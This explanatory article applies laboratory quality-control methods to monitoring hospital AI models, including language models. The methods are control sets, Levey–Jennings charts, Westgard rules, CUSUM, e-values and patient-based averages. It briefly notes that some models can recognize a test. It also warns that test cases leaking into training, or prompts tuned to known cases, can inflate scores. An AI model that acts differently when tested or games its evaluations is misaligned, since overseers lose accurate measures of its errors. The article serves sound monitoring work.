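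According to the medical education site Omnicuris, van Rossum and colleagues take scenarios from the model's original validation studies and automatically compare the current input and output values with the established values. Checking both inputs and outputs helps locate a fault. For example, if a software update made the hospital's system send a tumor marker in the wrong unit, the input would no longer match the established value. If the inputs matched but the prediction differed, the fault would more likely be in the model or the software that runs it.

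This method suits a model like mSTOP because a fixed calculation should give the same number every time. It would be harder to use with a language model, which can express a correct answer in many ways. The method mainly tests whether the system still works as it did during validation. If a new drug helped patients who used to be beyond treatment, mSTOP's predictions could become wrong while every scenario still matched its expected answer. Omnicuris gives no figures for how many faults the method has caught.

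Eisenhofer, Peitzsch and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of steroidomics-based machine learning for diagnosis of primary aldosteronism*, used physical controls instead. In primary aldosteronism, the adrenal glands produce too much of the hormone aldosterone, which raises blood pressure. They measured seven steroids in pools of plasma from patients with and without the disorder, and a model turned the measurements into a probability of disease. This tested the analyzer and the model together. The steroid measurements had an average coefficient of variation (CV) of 12.0%, but the model's score had a CV of only 2.5%.

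A stable score is useful to doctors, but it could fail to reveal a fault in the model. Many models add up the evidence on a scale called log-odds and then convert the total into a probability. If a fault lowers the log-odds by 0.5, a score of 0.98 drops only to 0.97, while a score of 0.50 drops to 0.38. Scores for controls from patients who clearly have the disease would therefore barely change, so a laboratory that monitors such a model needs some controls with scores near the level at which doctors would act.

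### Building a control set for a language model

Suppose hospital staff ask a language model questions about medicines, and the system searches the hospital's guidelines before the model answers. The pharmacy wants a control set of 200 cases.

The cases should come from the log of real questions, since invented ones tend to be too tidy. Real users misspell drug names, leave out the patient's weight and paste in half a page of notes. The pharmacy should remove anything that identifies a patient but otherwise leave the questions as written. Collecting real questions is much easier than obtaining patient blood, because copying a question doesn't use it up.

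A purely random sample would contain too few high-harm questions, those where a wrong answer could seriously injure someone. Suppose 5% of questions are high-harm, 25% are borderline ones that the model sometimes gets wrong, and 70% are easy. A random sample of 200 would include only about 10 high-harm questions. The pharmacy might instead choose 50 high-harm, 50 borderline and 100 easy ones.

The raw score then no longer reflects ordinary use. If the model gets 5 high-harm questions, 10 borderline ones and 1 easy one wrong, its error rate on the control set is 16 out of 200, or 8%. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's share of real questions gives (0.05 × 10%) + (0.25 × 20%) + (0.70 × 1%), or 6.2%. The pharmacy can use either figure to look for changes, as long as it does not switch between them.

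Next, two pharmacists should independently write the reference answers without seeing the model's output, which might influence them. A third pharmacist can settle disagreements. Each reference answer should be a short list of facts that the model's answer must include and claims that it must not make. It also needs a date, the names of its authors and the guideline that supports it.

The test questions have to go through the same system that staff use, with the same standing instructions, document search and settings. If the pharmacy sends them straight to the supplier's model, the pharmacy won't detect a broken search index. The questions should also look like ordinary ones, since some models can recognize a test. The pharmacy can use invented patient identities to keep test answers out of real records.

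The pharmacy also has to run the set several times before it can interpret a change in the score. Suppose the model gets an average of 160 out of 200 right. The score will typically vary by about 6 from run to run if the model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, but it won't vary at all if the model always gets the same 160 right. The average is the same in both cases, so the pharmacy has to measure the variation between runs, preferably on different days, as laboratories do.

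Grading takes the most time. If two pharmacists each spend 10 minutes on every reference answer, 200 cases take about 67 hours of their combined time. Twenty initial runs produce 4,000 answers, and grading them at two minutes each takes another 133 hours. A judge model could grade most of them, with pharmacists checking a sample, as long as the hospital keeps the judge model and its instructions unchanged.

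Finally, the pharmacy should test whether the control set is commutable, using the same method as for reagent lots. Before an update, staff run the control set and a fresh sample of real questions through both the old and the new version. If accuracy stays at 92% on the control set but falls from 91% to 83% on the real questions, the set is missing something that users encounter. Accuracy could also fall only on the control set, for example if an update makes the model refuse bare questions about lethal doses, which are common in the set, while it still answers doctors who explain the situation. With 200 real questions, this comparison requires grading 400 more answers, so it makes sense for major updates but not every week.

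### How a control set becomes unreliable

Reference answers need an expiry date, like the one on a vial of control material. If a new guideline halves the maximum dose of a drug, a system that gives the new dose will fail the old test case, and one that still gives the dangerous dose will pass. If 2% of reference answers go out of date each month, about 11% will be wrong after six months, and a system that answered every question correctly would score only about 89%.

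The pharmacy can limit this by linking each case to its guideline and reviewing the case whenever the guideline changes. This works well for the hospital's own documents, but someone has to watch for outside changes such as drug recalls. Staff should not rewrite a reference answer just because an updated model gives a different one, since this could hide a real fault, just as resetting a control target without checking patient samples could in a laboratory.

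New test cases may be easier or harder than the ones they replace, so the pharmacy should run the old and new sets side by side for a while. If the system scores 92% on the old set and 87% on the new one in the same week, the difference probably comes from the cases. Without the overlap, the lower score would look like a decline in the system's performance.

A language model can learn the answers to test cases that end up in its training data, a problem called leakage. This may happen if someone publishes the cases online or if the supplier trains on questions that customers submit. Leakage has no real counterpart in the laboratory, because an analyzer can't memorize a control sample. Staff can cause a similar problem without retraining the model, by adjusting the system's instructions until it passes the known cases.

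Leaked test cases can hide a decline in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and 30% of the control set then leaks into the training data for its next version. The new version answers all the leaked questions correctly but only 74% of the others. Its score on the control set is (0.3 × 100%) + (0.7 × 74%), or about 82%, so the model seems to have improved although users get more wrong answers.

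The hospital can reduce the risk with little effort by keeping the set private and forbidding the supplier by contract to train on it, though it can't easily verify that the supplier complies. The pharmacy can also hold back 60 of the 200 cases and run them only occasionally. A much lower score on these than on the other 140 would suggest leakage or too much adjustment to the familiar cases. But with 60 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 85% by about 5 percentage points, so this method can detect only large gaps. The pharmacy can also alter the known cases, for instance by giving the patient failing kidneys, so that the correct dose changes and a memorized answer would be wrong. Each altered case needs a new reference answer, so this takes nearly as much work as writing new cases.

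A control set can also become saturated, meaning the system gets almost everything right. Some easy cases are worth keeping because they rarely cause false alarms and a sudden fall from 100% is hard to miss. But they react little to a modest decline, for the same reason that a score of 0.98 barely moves. If an update makes the model worse only at difficult questions, a set of easy ones won't detect the decline. As the model improves, the pharmacy should keep replacing some easy cases with harder ones from the recent log, with a period of overlap each time.

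Even a well-maintained set covers very little of what users ask. If staff ask 10,000 questions a month, a set of 200 cases is 2% of that number. A system that answered all 200 of a random sample of questions correctly could still have an error rate of about 1.5%, or 150 wrong answers a month.

High scores on prepared cases are also weak evidence of how a system will perform in ordinary use. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe an AI-based robot that sorts blood tubes and checks them for problems. When researchers ran 1,000 tubes through it five times under seven planned scenarios, 99.98% of the 5,000 results were correct. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad warn against expecting the same in routine work, where errors do not occur in the proportions that the researchers chose. The 5,000 results are also less informative than they appear, because they come from repeated runs. The repeats show that the robot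 handles the same tubes consistently, but not how it would handle a kind of tube that was not among the 1,000.

The proportions in a test set matter most when the event is rare. Suppose a system catches 95% of samples that carry the wrong patient's name and wrongly flags 1% of correct samples. In a test set with 100 of each, 95 of its 96 alarms are real. If one in 2,000 routine samples has the wrong name, the system raises about 20 false alarms for each real one. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad cite a study of such systems, mostly in children, that simulated low prevalence. The share of alarms that were real ranged from 1% to 75%, depending on the alarm threshold and the blood-count data used.

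Weighting can correct for known differences in proportions, as with the high-harm questions, but not for kinds of questions that are missing from the set. If nurses start pasting in photographs of handwritten drug charts, the control set will not measure how well the system reads them until someone adds examples.

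## Setting alarm limits and reading a control chart

Control results vary a little from day to day even when nothing is wrong, so staff need to know how large a change should make them stop and investigate. Limits that are too tight waste staff time on false alarms and may lead staff to stop taking alarms seriously, while limits that are too loose let wrong results go out. Laboratories set their limits with a Levey–Jennings chart. The same idea works for an AI model's errors, but the calculation changes because staff count errors instead of measuring a concentration.

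### Drawing a Levey–Jennings chart

A laboratory calculates the limits on the chart from its first 20 or more control results. WHO's *Calculation of Mean and Standard Deviation* gives an example with 20 cholesterol results between 188 and 194 milligrams per deciliter. Their mean is 190.45 and their standard deviation is 1.93, so limits set 3 standard deviations from the mean would be about 184.7 and 196.2.

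Twenty results give only a rough estimate of the SD. In this example, the true SD could plausibly be between 1.5 and 2.8. If it were 2.8, the limits would be only about 2 SD from the mean, and false alarms would be much more common than the laboratory expects. Gruber and colleagues therefore treat the first values as initial estimates. Results that accumulate later also reflect slower kinds of variation.

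In *The Levey-Jennings Control Chart*, Barry draws charts for two cholesterol controls, one with a mean of 200 and an SD of 4, the other with a mean of 250 and an SD of 5. The horizontal axis shows the day and the vertical axis the result. Horizontal lines mark the mean and the limits, which for the first control are 192 and 208 at 2 SD, and 188 and 212 at 3 SD. Each day staff plot the new result and join it to the previous one, which makes trends and sudden jumps easier to see. While the analyzer is working normally, about 1 result in 22 falls outside the 2 SD limits and 1 in 370 outside the 3 SD limits.

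Both controls can share a chart if staff convert each result into its distance from that control's mean in SDs. A result of 209 on the first control is (209 − 200) / 4, or 2.25 SD above the mean. Westgard QC's *FAQ's about Multirule QC* recommends this method and advises leaving all results from a failed run out of later calculations of the mean and SD. Otherwise each fault would widen the limits and make the next fault harder to detect.

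### The Westgard rules

Checking each result against a single limit misses patterns across results. Four results in a row that are each 1.5 SD too high would all fall within a 2 SD limit, but this would rarely happen by chance. James Westgard and colleagues therefore published a set of combined rules in 1981. In most of the rules' names, the first number is how many results must exceed a limit and the second is the limit in SDs, so "1-3s" means one result beyond 3 SD. In *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, Westgard compares them to his daughter's curfew, which she would be in trouble for breaking if she stayed out once after three, twice after two or four times after one.

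Barry provides 28 days of practice results for the two cholesterol controls, and they break every one of the main rules.

| Rule | What breaks it | What it mainly detects | Example from Barry's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One result more than 2 SD from the mean | Bias or scatter (usually only a warning) | Day 6: 263 on the second control |
| 1-3s | One result more than 3 SD from the mean | Scatter or a large bias | Day 5: 186 on the first control |
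| 2-2s | Two consecutive results beyond the same 2 SD limit | Bias | Day 8: 209 and 264 |
| R-4s | In one run, one result more than 2 SD too high and another more than 2 SD too low | Scatter | Day 11: 190 and 261 |
| 4-1s | Four consecutive results beyond the same 1 SD limit | Bias | Days 16 and 17: 205, 259, 209 and 257 |
| 10-x | Ten consecutive results on the same side of the mean | Bias | Days 18 to 27: the first control is always below 200 |

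Bias tends to move both controls in the same direction. The results on day 8 might therefore come from a bad calibration or a deteriorating reagent. Scatter can push them in opposite directions, so on day 11 staff might look for air bubbles in the reagent or incomplete mixing.

The rule that triggers an alarm is only a clue to the cause. Westgard QC associates 1-3s with scatter, while Giannoli and colleagues list it as a sign of either scatter or bias. Walker, Pearson and Schmidt (2020), in *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control*, simulated results with added bias and no extra scatter. When the bias was 3 SD, 1-3s accounted for 84% of the alarms.

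When staff checked charts by hand, they used the 1-2s rule as a warning to check the other rules. Software can apply all the rules at once and doesn't need the warning. Neither staff nor software can detect a fault that clears before the next control. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a clot in the pipette, which may spoil a few patient samples and then clear. Similarly, a daily test of an AI system would miss an hour-long failure of its document search between tests.

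### False alarms and missed faults

With two controls in each run, 2 SD limits give a false alarm in about 9% of runs, and 3 SD limits in about 0.5%. But the wider limits miss more real faults. Suppose a bad reagent raises both controls by 2 SD. Each control then has about a 16% chance of exceeding the upper 3 SD limit, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84², or 29%. With 2 SD limits, the chance is 75%.

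*Precision quality control* (Schmidt, Moore and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey which found that most laboratories use 2 SD limits for all their tests. According to Barry, many of them deal with the false alarms by repeating the control and carrying on if the second result is acceptable. In effect, they reject a run only after two bad results, which is something like using the 2-2s rule, and that rule is not very sensitive on its own.

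Westgard aims to detect at least 90% of medically important errors with false alarms in no more than 5% of runs, and recommends adding other rules if 3 SD limits alone can't do this. Walker and colleagues measured how much the extra rules help when there is only one control. Adding 2-2s to 1-3s raised the chance of detecting a 2 SD shift from 16% to 24%. Adding 4-1s, 10-x and R-4s as well raised it to 29%. The false alarm rate rose from 0.27% with 1-3s alone to 0.63% with the full set. On average, the full set therefore needs about 3 or 4 control results to detect the shift, compared with about 6 for 1-3s alone, but it gives a false alarm about every 160 results instead of every 370.

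Nearly all the improvement came from the 2-2s and 4-1s rules. A second control measurement would have helped as much as the four extra rules did. Two controls with plain 3 SD limits also detect a 2 SD shift 29% of the time, with slightly fewer false alarms.

Schmidt and colleagues made a broader comparison by simulating an analyzer that tests patient samples in batches of 100. Between batches, its bias had a 0.5% to 5% chance of changing by a random amount, up to 6 SD in either direction. They compared five sets of Westgard rules with simple charts whose limits ranged from 1.5 to 5 SD. For the same risk of missing a serious error, the Westgard rules gave slightly fewer false alarms, but only when the total allowable error was less than 3 SD. The advantage had disappeared by 4 SD.

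An unbiased test with an allowable error of 3 SD has a sigma of 3, so the extra rules seem to help mainly with tests that are barely accurate enough. If the allowable error is 6 SD, only large shifts matter, and 3 SD limits detect these almost immediately. The exact cutoff is less certain, because Schmidt and colleagues assumed that small and large changes were equally likely and say very little is known about how bias changes in practice.

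A trial in an Italian hospital laboratory offers weak support for simpler rules. In *Implementation of new Westgard rules suggested by the Westgard Advisor software*, Cristelli, Occhipinti and colleagues (2025) replaced three rules with sets that the software recommended, most of them larger, for five blood-protein tests. After two months the average CV was still 4.2%, and the average sigma had barely changed. This evidence is weak because new alarm rules don't make an analyzer more precise, and the trial did not measure how quickly the rules detected faults. Staff did struggle to follow the rules about 8, 10 or 12 consecutive results, because the controls broke them so often.

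### Counting an AI model's errors

Suppose a company has a large bank of questions with reference answers. Each day its staff draw 400 of them at random and put them to the company's language model. Over several weeks, the model gets 2% wrong. The expected number of errors is 8 a day, with an SD of

√(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.8

The mean plus 3 SD is 16.4, so staff investigate if there are 17 or more errors.

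The binomial distribution gives the exact chance of each possible count. If the error rate is still 2%, the chance of 17 or more errors on a given day is 0.3%, or about one false alarm every 300 days. This is more than twice the chance that a normal distribution gives for a result more than 3 SD above the mean, because counts of rare events have a longer tail on the high side. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the chance of an alarm is 43% a day. The average wait for an alarm is 2.3 days, and there is a 94% chance of one within five days.

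Smaller increases take much longer to detect. If the error rate rises to 3%, the chance of an alarm is about 10% a day and the average wait is 10 days. A smaller sample also makes increases harder to detect. With 100 questions a day, a limit of 7 errors gives a similar false alarm rate but detects a doubling of the error rate on only 11% of days.

This example has no lower limit, because the mean minus 3 SD is below zero. But a day without any errors should happen only about once in 3,200 days, so if one occurs, staff should check whether the grading has failed or the questions have leaked into the model's training data.

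The 2% baseline is also an estimate, based on 8,000 questions over 20 days, and the true error rate could plausibly be between 1.7% and 2.3%. If it were 2.3%, a limit of 17 would give a false alarm about every 80 days instead of every 300. Like a laboratory, the company should therefore revise its limits as it collects more data, leaving out any days when the model had a known fault.

### When the questions stay the same

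These limits are wrong if staff use the same 400 questions every day. Suppose the model always fails the same 8 questions and gets the rest right. The count is then 8 every day, with an SD of zero. If an update makes the model fail 8 more questions, the count doubles to 16, but the chart gives no alarm.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains the difference by separating random variation in a model's answers to the same question from random variation in difficulty between samples of questions. Fresh questions involve both, so the binomial formula applies. With fixed questions, only the variation in answers affects the daily count.

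If the answers are independent, the variance of the count is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the questions, where p is the chance that the model gets a particular question wrong. Suppose the model always fails 4 questions, fails another 20 one time in five, and never fails the rest. The expected count is still 8, but the variance is 20 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2, and the SD is about 1.8. The 3 SD limit is 13.4, so staff should investigate at 14 errors. If the model then starts to fail 8 of the other questions every time, the chance of an alarm on the first day is 93%. With the old limit of 17, it would be 37%. Staff won't know these probabilities, so they have to estimate the SD from the control set's initial runs.

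Staff can also compare the answers question by question. Suppose that after an update, the model gets 8 questions wrong that it used to get right, and no answers change the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 8 would go the same way only 0.8% of the time. A rise from 8 errors to 16 would be much weaker evidence if the model had answered different questions before and after the update, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that comparing answers to the same questions can reveal differences several times smaller than comparing overall scores can.

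Fixed questions are therefore better for detecting change, while fresh questions give a better estimate of the error rate across the whole bank. A company could use both, as long as it calculates separate limits for each.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

An alarm on the daily chart depends only on that day's errors. With a limit of 17, three consecutive days of 15 errors each would not trigger an alarm. But at an error rate of 2%, the chance of three consecutive days with at least 15 errors each is only about 4 in a million.

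A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward. It compares two explanations: that the error rate is still p0, or that it has risen to p1. An error is p1/p0 times as likely under the second explanation as under the first, and a correct answer is (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) times as likely. If the answers are independent, the ratio for a whole series is the product of the individual ratios. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. After each answer, staff or software add

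- ln(p1/p0) for an error
- ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) for a correct answer

The second number is negative, so correct answers lower the sum. If the sum would fall below zero, it is set to zero. Otherwise, months of good performance would build up a large credit that later errors would have to cancel. The chart gives an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, h.

If p0 is 2% and p1 is 4%, an error adds ln 2, or 0.693, and a correct answer subtracts 0.0206, so about 34 correct answers cancel one error.

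| Next answers | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 correct | None, because the sum is already zero | 0 |
| 1 error | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 correct | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| 1 error | +0.69 | 1.18 |
| 40 correct | −0.82 | 0.36 |
| 1 error | +0.69 | 1.05 |
| 60 correct | −1.24, stopping at zero | 0 |

The sum tends to rise when the error rate is above about 2.9% and to fall when it is lower. At 400 questions a day, a threshold of about 6.4 gives one false alarm roughly every 300 days, the same as the daily chart. The CUSUM detects a rise to 4% after an average of about 1.8 days, compared with 2.3 for the daily chart, and a rise to 3% after about 6 days, compared with 10. In the example with 15 errors a day, each day adds about 2.5 to the sum, so the alarm comes on the third day.

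Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, tested 3 SD and CUSUM charts on simulated streams of medical images. In one simulation, a clinic sent 100 CT images a day to a model designed for horizontal slices of the body. After a month, the share of images in the wrong orientation rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The CUSUM chart gave an alarm two days after the change. A 3 SD chart of the daily average gave an alarm on day 37 but then returned to normal, so staff might have dismissed the alarm as a fluke. Both charts monitored the model's inputs, and the simulation did not test whether the misoriented images led to wrong diagnoses.

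CUSUM works best when the two explanations describe the data well, which is easy with right-or-wrong answers and harder with complicated signals. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM within a single answer to find the point at which a language model starts to make things up. A version that assumed normally distributed signals took 41 tokens (words or parts of words) to raise an alarm. A version that learned the pattern from data took 11 to 13, counting only the cases it caught. The theoretical minimum was 1.3 tokens.

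Walker and colleagues say that clinical laboratories rarely use CUSUM despite these advantages. A Levey–Jennings chart is easier to draw by hand and to explain, but those benefits matter little when software already grades and records every answer.

### Checking after every answer

Many statistical tests are designed for a fixed amount of data, analyzed once. If staff repeat a test with a 5% false alarm rate after every new answer, the chance of at least one false alarm rises above 5%.

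Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing caused false alarms in a monitor for a judge model. The judge model regularly regraded a fixed set of answers that people had already graded, and the monitor looked for changes in the gap between its grades and theirs. Li describes repeating a standard test (a z-test) on the most recent results as the usual industry practice. On two datasets, this gave false alarms in 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In 16 of 60 streams from the first dataset that did contain a change, the alarm came before the change, so these apparent successes were also false alarms.

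Li's alternative uses e-values. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and bets that the error rate has doubled from 2% to 4%. Each error multiplies the money by 2, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the error rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is (0.02 × 2) + (0.98 × 0.96/0.98), which is exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit.

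The chance that a gambler in a fair game ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. Staff who investigate when the e-value reaches 20 therefore have at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, however often they check it. To keep that chance to at most α, they would set the threshold at 1/α.

The logarithm of this e-value changes by the same steps as the CUSUM above, but it can fall below zero, so it reacts slowly after a long period of good performance. Over 25 days at an error rate of 2%, the logarithm would fall by an average of about 63. If the error rate then doubled, it would take roughly another 21 days to reach the threshold, compared with less than 2 for the CUSUM. The CUSUM is faster because it keeps restarting from zero, but if it runs long enough it is certain to give a false alarm eventually. For a system that will run for years, an occasional false alarm is probably better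 than three weeks of undetected errors. An e-value test suits a limited period, such as the month after an update, or a monitor that restarts on a schedule with a fixed allowance for false alarms each time.

In Li's experiments, the e-value test gave false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams, within its limit of 10%. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, which is closely related to CUSUM, with a threshold set on 60 extra streams. It stayed within its false alarm limit but detected a subtle change of judge model in only 8% of streams on one dataset and 40% on the other, compared with at least 83% for the e-value test. The problem with the repeated z-test would occur in other systems too. The comparison with Page–Hinkley is less general because it depends on how Li set up each method and which changes Li chose to test.

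### When errors come in groups

The calculations so far assume that one error does not make another more likely. A random daily draw from a large question bank roughly meets this assumption, but real users' questions may not. During a flu outbreak, for example, hundreds of people may ask about the same drug, and a model that gets one answer wrong will probably get many wrong. Suppose errors come in groups of four. The average of 8 errors a day is then an average of two groups a day, and the SD doubles to about 5.7. The limit of 17 then gives a false alarm on about 5% of days instead of 0.3%.

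Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that such dependence is normal once a model is in use. Earlier messages affect later answers, users change their questions in response to what they read, and the documents the system searches change. Xie recommends monitoring a score for each whole interaction, such as whether the user had to correct the answer, and setting the alarm threshold from the score's behavior during a reference period. The article includes no experiments.

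Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show how badly a monitor can perform when its assumptions fail. They used a monitor based on the same betting principle to watch AI forecasts of quantities such as weather, traffic and electricity use. Its guarantee assumed that the order of the forecast errors carried no information. Under that assumption, it should have given a false alarm in no more than about 7 of 135 runs. It gave alarms in all 135, although Han and Qu had not altered the data. On artificial data that met the assumption, the same monitor gave an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

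Each alarm also made the forecasting system adapt faster, so false alarms made the forecasts worse. During one disturbance in the weather data, the error was 12 times as large as without the monitor. An alarm should therefore not change a system automatically until the system's owner has tested both the alarm and the response on a period when the system was working normally.

The live error rate can also change without any change in the model. It will rise, for example, if customers start asking harder questions. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) deals with a similar problem in lending. Its monitor takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests whether the model assigned the right relative risks to individual loans, so a general rise in defaults does not trigger it. A company could chart easy and hard questions separately, so that a change in the mix would not look like a decline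 in accuracy.

### Watching many charts at once

Even a low false alarm rate adds up over many charts. Gruber and colleagues consider a laboratory that runs two controls for each of 20 tests. With 2 SD limits, each round of controls produces an average of about 1.8 false alarms and has an 84% chance of producing at least one. With 3 SD limits, the chance of at least one is about 10%.

Suppose the company monitors its model on 30 tasks, each with 400 fresh questions a day and a limit of 17 errors. The chance of at least one false alarm is then nearly 10% a day. Raising the limit to 21 errors reduces that chance to about 0.2%. But the chance of detecting a doubled error rate in one task also falls, from 43% to 13% a day, so detection takes about 8 days on average instead of 2.3.

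With CUSUM, making false alarms rarer delays detection much less. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, so raising the threshold by ln 30, or about 3.4, makes false alarms about 30 times rarer on each chart. This adds only about 430 questions, or roughly one day, to the average time needed to detect a doubling of the error rate. Li uses the same principle with e-values. One of Li's experiments has 30 charts, one for each of five quality scores on each of six topics, so Li multiplies the alarm threshold by 30, from 10 to 300.

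Combining the charts would avoid the problem, but it can hide a fault that affects only one task. Li simulated a mild decline in a single topic. One combined chart for each quality score never detected the decline, even when the expensive judge model graded 30% of the answers. Separate charts detected it at the same grading rates, though not in every run.

Thirty tasks with 400 questions each also produce 12,000 answers to grade every day, which is practical only with a judge model. This is another reason to keep separate charts only for the high-risk tasks.

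Laboratories have decades of routine experience with Levey–Jennings charts, while the newer methods for AI have a much shorter record. Zamzmi and colleagues simulated their clinic, Li replayed existing datasets, and Han and Qu replayed recorded forecasts. None of these tests involved staff responding to alarms about a language model in daily use, so it remains uncertain how often false alarms occur in practice and how much work they take to investigate. Before relying on a chart, a company can at least run it on several months of its own records and count how many alarms it would have had to investigate.

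## Estimating the error rate in live use

Users' questions arrive without reference answers, so a company can't count errors in live use the way it does on a control set. Its staff can grade a sample of answers by hand, which is slow, or watch for indirect signs of errors. Laboratories have used indirect signs since the 1960s in patient-based quality control, which monitors an instrument with running statistics on real patient results.

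### Averaging patients' results

You can learn little about an analyzer from a single sodium result, because patients differ. The average of the last 100 patients varies much less, and if it rises and stays high, either the patients have changed or the analyzer has. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative study on the quality control effectiveness of AI-PBRTQC and traditional PBRTQC*, trace the method to 1965, when Hoffman and colleagues began to track the "average of normals".

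Software now updates the average after every result. A simple moving average drops the oldest result from a block of, say, 100. An exponentially weighted average lets old results fade instead:

new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × latest result

With λ at 0.02, its memory is roughly as long as that of a block of 100.

Extreme results can distort the average. If 99 patients have an average creatinine of 80 and one dialysis patient has 800, the average of all 100 is about 87. Laboratories therefore set truncation limits and leave out any result beyond them. The choice of limits can greatly change the false positive rate. In Dong and colleagues' data on ALT, a liver enzyme, the rate was 15% when the software kept results from 6 to 29 units per liter, and 1.8% when it kept only those from 10 to 25. But narrow limits can also hide a fault, because results that the fault pushes past the limits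 are left out of the average.

Specialists compare these methods by the number of patients affected before detection, which counts the patient results a fault distorts before the alarm. Daily control samples can do badly on this measure. If a laboratory tests 400 patients between control runs and a fault starts at a random moment, the fault affects about 200 patients on average before the next run, even if that run is certain to detect it.

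Two studies used real faults. In Dong and colleagues' laboratory, the patient average for cholesterol triggered an alarm on September 19, three days before the control samples showed a significant bias. The laboratory blamed a reagent bottle that had been open too long. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* reanalyzed stored results from the laboratory whose controls had missed the faulty reagent. A moving average of 100 patients would have raised an alarm on March 20, 2016, about two months before the recall. However, its limits were 40% from the mean and the fault raised results by only 15% to 20%, so chance or a change in patients must have contributed to the alarm. The same moving average missed a later fault that lowered results by 20%.

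### A comparison on tumor markers

Tumor markers are difficult to monitor this way. Results for CEA, one of the most common, had a mean of 6 and an SD of 46 at a Beijing hospital, because a few patients with cancer have very high values. Without truncation, the average of 100 results would have an SD of 4.6, or about three quarters of the mean. In their recommendations, Giannoli and colleagues call patient averages not relevant for tumor markers.

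Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Clinical Laboratory Quality Control Performance of AI-PBRTQC*, tested whether AI could help. They set up each method on that hospital's results for six markers from January to August 2025 and tested it on results from September to November. For each kind of error, they took ten stretches of 3,000 consecutive results, chose a random starting point in each, and altered every result after it. The smaller errors equaled the total allowable error of 25%, and the larger ones were twice that.

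The traditional method tracked an exponentially weighted average of the results. The best AI method used a neural network to predict each result from the patient's age, sex, diagnosis, hospital department and a baseline value. It tracked the difference between the actual and predicted results, which removes much of the variation between patients. With both methods set to give false alarms on 0.1% of results, the neural network reduced the number of patients affected before detection by an average of 62%. For example, when results for the marker CA19-9 fell by 25%, the neural network reduced the number from 212 to 91. A second AI method, which sorted patients into groups, did 23% worse than the traditional one.

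The main weakness is that Su and colleagues simulated the errors. Each one began suddenly and stayed the same size, whereas a real reagent may deteriorate over weeks or affect only some samples. Su and colleagues also left the slowest detection in each set of ten out of their averages, and only about half of the improvements were statistically significant. Both the neural network and the traditional method missed one of the smaller errors in CA19-9. For another marker, both gave five times as many false alarms as intended until Su and colleagues widened the limits.

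They do report one real case, in which staff had waited too long to centrifuge a batch of blood samples. The neural network raised an alarm a day before the traditional method. This is only one event, but it shows an advantage of using patient results. Control material doesn't go through the same handling as a patient's blood, so it would not have revealed the delay.

### When the patients change

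Patient averages work only if the mix of patients is stable. Giannoli and colleagues advise leaving out dialysis and intensive care patients, because their results are unusual and the number of these patients varies. The mix can also change with the hour and day, since a clinic may send all its samples on Monday morning. The review *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) describes a method that includes the hour and day of the week in its calculations for this reason.

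Even with a stable mix, these methods detect lasting shifts but usually miss isolated errors. Lorde and colleagues describe this as a key limitation. It is more serious for language models, because a typical analyzer fault affects every sample for a while, whereas a language model may invent one drug interaction among a thousand good answers.

### Shifts in an AI system's inputs and outputs

The closest AI counterpart is to track a model's inputs and outputs. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system at Mayo Clinic. It monitors Control Tower, a model that predicts which hospital patients need palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs, such as laboratory values and vital signs, and runs about 80,000 times a day. Charts compare the last two weeks of inputs and predicted risks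 with the model's training data. Four people take turns checking the charts every Monday and Thursday, usually for 5 to 10 minutes.

The charts once showed a gradual fall in the number of troponin blood tests. Doctors were still ordering the test, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for it that the model did not recognize. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old input. The chart revealed the fault but could not show how many predictions, if any, were wrong because of it.

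A shift in outputs is even more ambiguous. If a model normally marks 10% of patients as high risk and the share rises to 14% in January, the model may be malfunctioning, or a flu outbreak may have filled the hospital with sicker patients. A model can also get worse without a shift in the number of alerts. If a sepsis model raises 100 alerts a week and 60 are correct, a fault could cut the correct alerts to 30 while the total stays at 100, and a chart of the total would not show the change.

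For language models, a company can track the length of answers, how often the model refuses, and how often it cites a document. These measures are easy to collect and good at revealing that something has changed, but they too depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a hospital's model refuses 2% of pharmacy questions and 10% of psychiatry questions. If psychiatry grows from 10% to 30% of questions, the overall refusal rate rises from 2.8% to 4.4%, even though the rate for each kind of question stays the same. The hospital can avoid this false signal by comparing each answer with what is normal for that kind of question, much as the neural network did with tumor markers.

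### Complaints, outcomes and clinicians' opinions

User complaints and corrections can't provide an error rate unless someone separately measures how many errors go unreported. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers a month and 200 are wrong. If users notice a quarter of the errors and report a fifth of those they notice, the company receives 10 complaints. A more prominent complaint button could double that number without any change in accuracy. Users are also least likely to notice the most convincing errors. Complaints are still valuable as examples to investigate.

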